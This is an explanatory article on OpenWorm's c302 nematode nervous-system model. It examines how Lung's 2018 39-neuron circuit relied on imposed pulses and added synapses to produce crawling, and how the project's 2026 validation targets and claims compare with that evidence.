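Randi and colleagues (2023) produced good evidence that zero is wrong. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in living worms while filming calcium in the rest of the head, and measured 23,433 pairs of neurons. For each pair they could estimate whether a signal got through, how strong and how fast it was, and whether it excited or inhibited the second neuron. The results differed from those of models based on anatomy. They then repeated the experiment in mutant worms that release neuropeptides poorly. Some signals disappeared, often between neurons with no direct connection, and some of the lost signals had taken less than a second in normal worms.

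OpenWorm plans to add neuropeptides to c302. On its page about the framework, it proposes including 31,479 interactions between peptides and receptors from a 2023 map by Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues. Each would adjust the conductance of channels in the receiving cell over several seconds. That timescale may suit slow changes, such as a shift from feeding to roaming, but it would be too slow to reproduce the fast signals Randi and colleagues found, which behave more like ordinary synaptic transmission. In the 2026 design document, neuropeptides are off by default.

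### Measurements c302 could use instead

OpenWorm has already collected much of the relevant data. Its toolbox has a page for each neuron. OpenWorm's *DD5*, for example, gives that motor neuron's transmitter as GABA, according to a 2024 atlas by Wang and colleagues, and lists AVKL and AVKR among the neurons that can reach it by neuropeptide. The Python package WormNeuroAtlas also provides gene expression data and Randi and colleagues' measurements, and Open Source Brain's record of the code includes a first c302 reader for that package from June 2023. Of all these data, however, only the identity of each cell's transmitter has an established role in c302's default model, through the polarity rule.

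OpenWorm intends to use Randi and colleagues' work mainly as a test. A contributor would calculate the correlation between the activity of each pair of neurons, once in the model and once in the recordings, and then compare the two sets of correlations. The target is a correlation of at least 0.5 between the sets. This is a useful check on the whole network, but it doesn't reliably show which guess is wrong. In the design document's example, a contributor's model has AVA and AVB active at opposite times, while in the recordings they are weakly active together. The contributor concludes that a synapse has the wrong polarity, but a wrong channel or a missing neuropeptide could produce the same mismatch. The measurements also cover the head, whereas most of the motor neurons for crawling lie further back. The toolbox page for DD5, for example, lists no measured functional connections.

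The CeNGEN consortium has measured which genes, including those for ion channels, are active in each class of worm neuron. OpenWorm plans to replace the single model neuron with 128 versions, one for each CeNGEN class, and to estimate each version's conductances from the activity of its ion channel genes. It hopes this will improve the match with measured functional connectivity by at least 20%.

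The weak point is the conversion from gene activity to conductance. A cell can make plenty of the messenger molecule for a channel without putting many working channels in its membrane, so OpenWorm needs neurons for which both gene activity and conductance are known. OpenWorm's *DD025* (2026) estimates that about 20 neurons have suitable electrical recordings. That is few for working out 15 separate relationships, one for each kind of channel in the planned library.

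*DD025* proposes to get around the shortage by predicting how a channel behaves from its amino acid sequence, using AI models of proteins such as AlphaFold 3. Eight days earlier, the design document for c302 had rejected a similar idea for the time being, because the team lacked the recordings needed to turn a protein structure into channel parameters. Even a successful prediction would give only the voltage and speed at which a channel opens, not how many of those channels a particular neuron has. For branched neurons, OpenWorm's *DD027* describes fitting one well-recorded cell and applying its values to the rest of its class, scaled by gene expression. Most of OpenWorm's design documents are still drafts, according to the project's roadmap.

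New recordings would help more directly, and methods for using them are improving. *Generation of biophysical neuron model parameters from recorded electrophysiological responses* presents a way to produce a neuron's many channel parameters from its measured responses. Nicoletti and colleagues followed their 2019 models with models of six more classes of neuron in 2024. According to the ModelDB entry, *C.elegans motor and interneurons (Nicoletti at al. 2024)*, these models reproduce published recordings and can simulate neurons with a channel removed. Removing a channel helps to distinguish between rival sets of parameters.

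Two of the six classes, VB and VD, are motor neurons in c302's crawling circuit, so their channels could replace the borrowed muscle channels where c302 has been used most. OpenWorm has the 2019 channels in NeuroML but has converted only some of the 2024 ones. It still has to check the channels and add them to c302, and its 2026 design document leaves cell specialisation off by default.

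## Did the simulated nervous system make the worm crawl?

In 2018, a c302 circuit of 39 neurons drove OpenWorm's simulated body forwards across a layer of agar for five seconds. The crawling rhythm came from timed pulses of current that Lung supplied, not from the neurons themselves. Lung also added the synapses that passed each bend along the body. Lung then reran the simulation without several of these aids, which showed how much the rest of the circuit contributed.

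### The circuit

Gleeson and colleagues describe the circuit in their paper, and Lung's thesis includes the full code. Two AVB interneurons connect by gap junctions to 18 B-type motor neurons, which excite muscles on the back (seven DB neurons) and belly (11 VB neurons). Another 19 motor neurons, the D-type, inhibit muscles on the back (six DD neurons) and belly (13 VD neurons). The circuit leaves out the worm's other 263 neurons.

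When a DB neuron becomes active, it excites nearby back muscles, which contract. It also excites VD neurons, which inhibit the belly muscles opposite, and it inhibits the DD neurons that would otherwise hold back the contraction. Half a cycle later the VB neurons do the same for the other side.

The paper gives parameter set C1 as the basis, but Lung's code and plots use C2, a smoother set that Lung derived from C1. Gleeson and colleagues may have counted C2 as a version of C1, but the difference matters because OpenWorm now cites the result in support of C1.

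### What Lung added

Lung injected a constant 15 pA into both AVB neurons to replace the input they would get from neurons outside the circuit. DB1 and VB1, the first neurons in the two B-type chains, received 3 pA pulses lasting 250 milliseconds. The pulses stood in for a central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. Lung assumed that the worm has such a circuit behind its head.

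The neurons that control the head muscles were missing too, so Lung stimulated those muscles directly with pulses of 4 pA. Each muscle's pulse starts 30 milliseconds after that of the muscle in front, so the wave in the head comes entirely from the script. A few muscles further back also get a single pulse at the beginning so that the worm does not start completely straight.

A different addition replaced proprioception. In a real worm, stretch receptors respond to a bend and excite the B-type neurons behind it. Lung approximated this with extra excitatory synapses between neighbouring DB neurons and between neighbouring VB neurons. c302 had no way of adding connections, so Lung wrote them into the connectome file. Their activity s follows this equation:

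`ds/dt = a_r × φ × (1 − s) − a_d × s`

Here φ rises from 0 to 1 with the sending neuron's voltage, and a_r and a_d are the rates at which the synapse turns on and off. The code gives the DB synapses a maximum conductance of 20 nS, compared with 0.001 nS for the gap junctions between the same neurons. The real difference is smaller, because s can't rise above a_r / (a_r + a_d). With Lung's rates of 0.08 and 18 per second, that limit is about 0.4%, so the conductance is at most 0.09 nS, still about 90 times that of a gap junction.

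The VB synapses turn off about four times as fast as the DB ones. Lung had tuned the two chains by hand so that a wave would pass more quickly from one VB neuron to the next, because there are 11 VB neurons along the body and only seven DB neurons.

These synapses respond to the voltage of the neuron in front and receive no feedback about the body's shape. If someone held the simulated worm straight, its neurons would send the same wave down the body.

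Lung also made the chemical synapses from DB to DD and from VB to VD inhibitory. By default, c302 makes all chemical synapses from B-type neurons excitatory, because these neurons release acetylcholine. Gleeson and colleagues call the circuit's polarities preliminary assumptions that need experimental validation.

Every pair of connected neurons got a connection count of one, though the real counts vary widely. OpenWorm's *DB1*, a toolbox page for that neuron, lists 31 chemical connections from DB1 to DD1 and 24 to VD2. It also lists five gap junction connections between DB1 and VB3, as many as between DB1 and DB2, but Lung's code sets the gap junctions between DB and VB neurons to zero. Such junctions would tend to bring the two sides' voltages together, which would work against the alternation that crawling needs.

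### Taking the additions away

The complete simulation produced waves of calcium that alternated between the back and belly muscles and travelled from head to tail, as they do in crawling worms. Lung then changed one assumption at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No current into AVB | B-type neurons behind DB1 and VB1 are less active, and so are the muscles |
| No pulses into DB1 and VB1 | Only the cells that Lung stimulates directly are active |
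| No added synapses between B-type neurons | Activity does not spread beyond DB1 and VB1 and the muscles they excite, apart from cells stimulated directly |
| Default polarities | Belly muscles get almost no excitation, and back muscles are also less active |
| Connection counts as weights | Some neurons receive too much current, which spoils the pattern |

The circuit could not start a rhythm from AVB's steady current, or pass one on without the added synapses. Gleeson and colleagues write that the pulses flow down the B-type chain through gap junctions, but Lung found these too weak to carry the signal. The weakness came partly from Lung's choice of conductance, which was a tenth of the 0.01 nS baseline in OpenWorm's 2026 design document, so the test does not show that the worm's real gap junctions would fail.

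With the default polarities, each DB neuron excited both VD and DD neurons, so the circuit inhibited muscles on both sides at once. Lung's change solved this problem in the model, but a real worm could avoid it in another way. For example, the excitation from DB to DD might be weak, or neurons outside the circuit might counteract it.

The last test is less informative. Lung had tuned the conductances with every count set to one, and restoring the real counts without retuning made some synapses many times stronger (about 31 times for the connection from DB1 to DD1). The pattern unsurprisingly broke down, and other conductances might have restored it. Lung lists testing them as future work.

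Experiments on real worms suggest that the model's silence without pulses is a fault. *Distributed rhythm generators underlie Caenorhabditis elegans forward locomotion* reports experiments that used light to control cells and destroyed parts of the forward-crawling circuit. They showed that several sections of the circuit could generate rhythms independently, whereas no section of the simulated circuit generates its own rhythm. Lung suggested replacing the pulses with an oscillating network or with motor neurons that oscillate by themselves.

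### A rhythm set in the code

The pulses into DB1 begin 190 milliseconds after the start and repeat every 800 milliseconds. The pulses into VB1 come 400 milliseconds later, and the head muscles follow the same cycle, which repeats 1.25 times per second. Lung gives averages of about 0.5 cycles per second for real worms crawling on a gel and 2 for worms swimming in water, so the simulated worm on agar bends about two and a half times as often as a real crawling worm.

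The imposed wave in the head is also faster than a real crawling bend. At 30 milliseconds per muscle, it would take about 0.7 seconds to pass along a full row of 24 muscles, while a real bend needs about 2.5 seconds to travel the worm's length.

A modeller could correct the frequency by changing 800 to 2,000 in the code, though the hand-tuned synapses might then need adjusting. The match would not show whether the neurons work like a worm's, because the modeller would have chosen the frequency.

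The fixed rhythm also prevents the circuit from adapting to its surroundings. Real worms bend faster in water than on a gel, but Lung's neurons would keep sending out 1.25 waves per second in any fluid. Lung describes an earlier model by Jordan Boyle that could adapt without a central pattern generator. Its stretch receptors responded to the body's bending, so a change in the surrounding fluid altered the movement and therefore the neurons' activity. Boyle's model produced crawling, swimming and movements in between.

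### From muscle calcium to a moving body

The crawling result in the 2018 paper covers only muscle activity. Gleeson and colleagues say that "initial work" had begun on using the calcium levels to drive Sibernetic. Lung's thesis, from December 2018, shows the next step.

Sibernetic models the body as particles connected by springs, some of which act as muscles by contracting when a signal arrives. *From decision to action* describes the same method applied to a swimming frog tadpole. For the worm, a script runs the c302 network in NEURON and passes each muscle's calcium level to Sibernetic. Lung shows seven snapshots of the resulting crawl.

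OpenWorm's earlier sine-wave tests had shown that Sibernetic could turn a suitable muscle wave into forward movement. Lung then replaced the sine waves with the output of model neurons. These neurons spread the pulses from DB1 and VB1 to the muscles behind the head and kept the two sides alternating. But the body's movement did not affect the neurons, so the simulation could not test whether real feedback would keep the wave going.

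Neither Gleeson and colleagues nor Lung reports the worm's speed or measures the shape of its bends in their accounts of the crawling circuit. Lung notes that Sibernetic's feature for comparing simulated movement with that of real worms was still under development.

Lung instead proposed a version of the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a real worm from a simulated one shown side by side. Matteo Cantarelli, a co-founder of OpenWorm, made such a video, but Lung's discussion of the results doesn't include viewers' scores. Even passing the test would be limited evidence about the nervous system, because a body driven by well-chosen sine waves might also fool people.

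Other groups have compared their models with real worm movement. *From head to tail* (Izquierdo and Beer, 2018) reports that a set of models matched the worm's speed and the overall form of its movement. These models could also start from a straight posture, a starting condition Lung avoided. *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion* uses recordings of worms moving through oil to choose its model's parameters. This makes the simulated movement more realistic, but the recordings can't also serve as an independent test of the model.

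### OpenWorm's 2026 targets

In its 2026 design document for c302, OpenWorm requires the simulated worm's speed, wavelength, frequency and amplitude to fall within 15% of recordings from William Schafer's laboratory. The movement must also be correctly classified as crawling or swimming. If those recordings have the average crawling frequency that Lung gives, the worm would have to bend about 0.43 to 0.58 times per second to pass, and the 2018 circuit, at 1.25, would fail.

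The design document gives no score for these targets, or for the separate target based on Randi and colleagues' recordings of neural activity. But it calls the 2018 circuit "validated" and cites validation against movement as a reason for making C1 the default. It also lists four scripts that may not exist yet, including one to extract the simulated worm's path from Sibernetic and one to compare that path with the laboratory recordings.

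OpenWorm also uses "validate" in a weaker sense, writing that the result validates c302 as capable of producing "locomotion-relevant network dynamics". That phrase fairly describes the muscle waves, but it doesn't support the claim about movement. If the simulation used C2, the evidence for C1 is also doubtful.

The quick test that contributors must pass is weaker still. It checks only that a movement file exists, as evidence of movement, and that the voltage traces of neurons and muscles are not flat. A worm that twitched on the spot could apparently pass. The full validation, which contributors must run before OpenWorm merges a change, is supposed to apply the 15% rule, but it needs the missing comparison tools.

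### What has followed

OpenWorm says it wants crawling to emerge from the full 302-neuron network working with the model muscles and body, but the only crawling result in the design document still comes from the 39-neuron circuit. The default configuration also selects the data reader that Lung used and "FW", the name of Lung's forward-crawling network. Backward movement and turning are options, but the document describes no working circuit for either.

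c302's failure to make the worm crawl unaided doesn't show that a more complete copy would fail, because nobody had copied the worm's channels, synaptic strengths or feedback from the body into it. The failure could still seem to count against brain emulation, the idea of reproducing a brain's function by copying its structure into a computer, since a method that hasn't worked for 302 neurons may seem unlikely to work for billions. In 2018, OpenWorm considered the work unfinished. People often asked when they could turn the simulation on, and Sarma and colleagues replied that prototype code already existed and that the connectome in c302 could drive the body, though not yet in enough detail for research. Their answer makes the connectome sound more capable than it was, since they wrote in the same paper that the neuron voltages at the start of the chain were "set manually".

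BAAIWorm, a newer model from another group, includes more of these features. Zhao and colleagues published it in December 2024, and OpenWorm calls it a "key benchmark" for comparison in its design document. According to OpenWorm's summary, it has 136 neurons with many compartments and 14 classes of ion channel. The neurons move a simulated body and receive information from the body and its surroundings, so the worm can steer in response to a chemical, whereas Lung's circuit could not respond to anything outside it.

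Zhao and colleagues set the synaptic weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the model's error. This is much more systematic than Lung's tuning by hand. Successful training shows that a network with this wiring and these channels can produce the target activity but, as with Lung's fits, not that the worm has the same weights.

OpenWorm plans to use a similar method. Gradient descent requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would alter the result. The newest version of Sibernetic can do this for the body, but c302 can't yet do it for the neurons. Once it can, OpenWorm wants to fit the neurons and body together to recordings of real movement. Its roadmap schedules this for a later phase.
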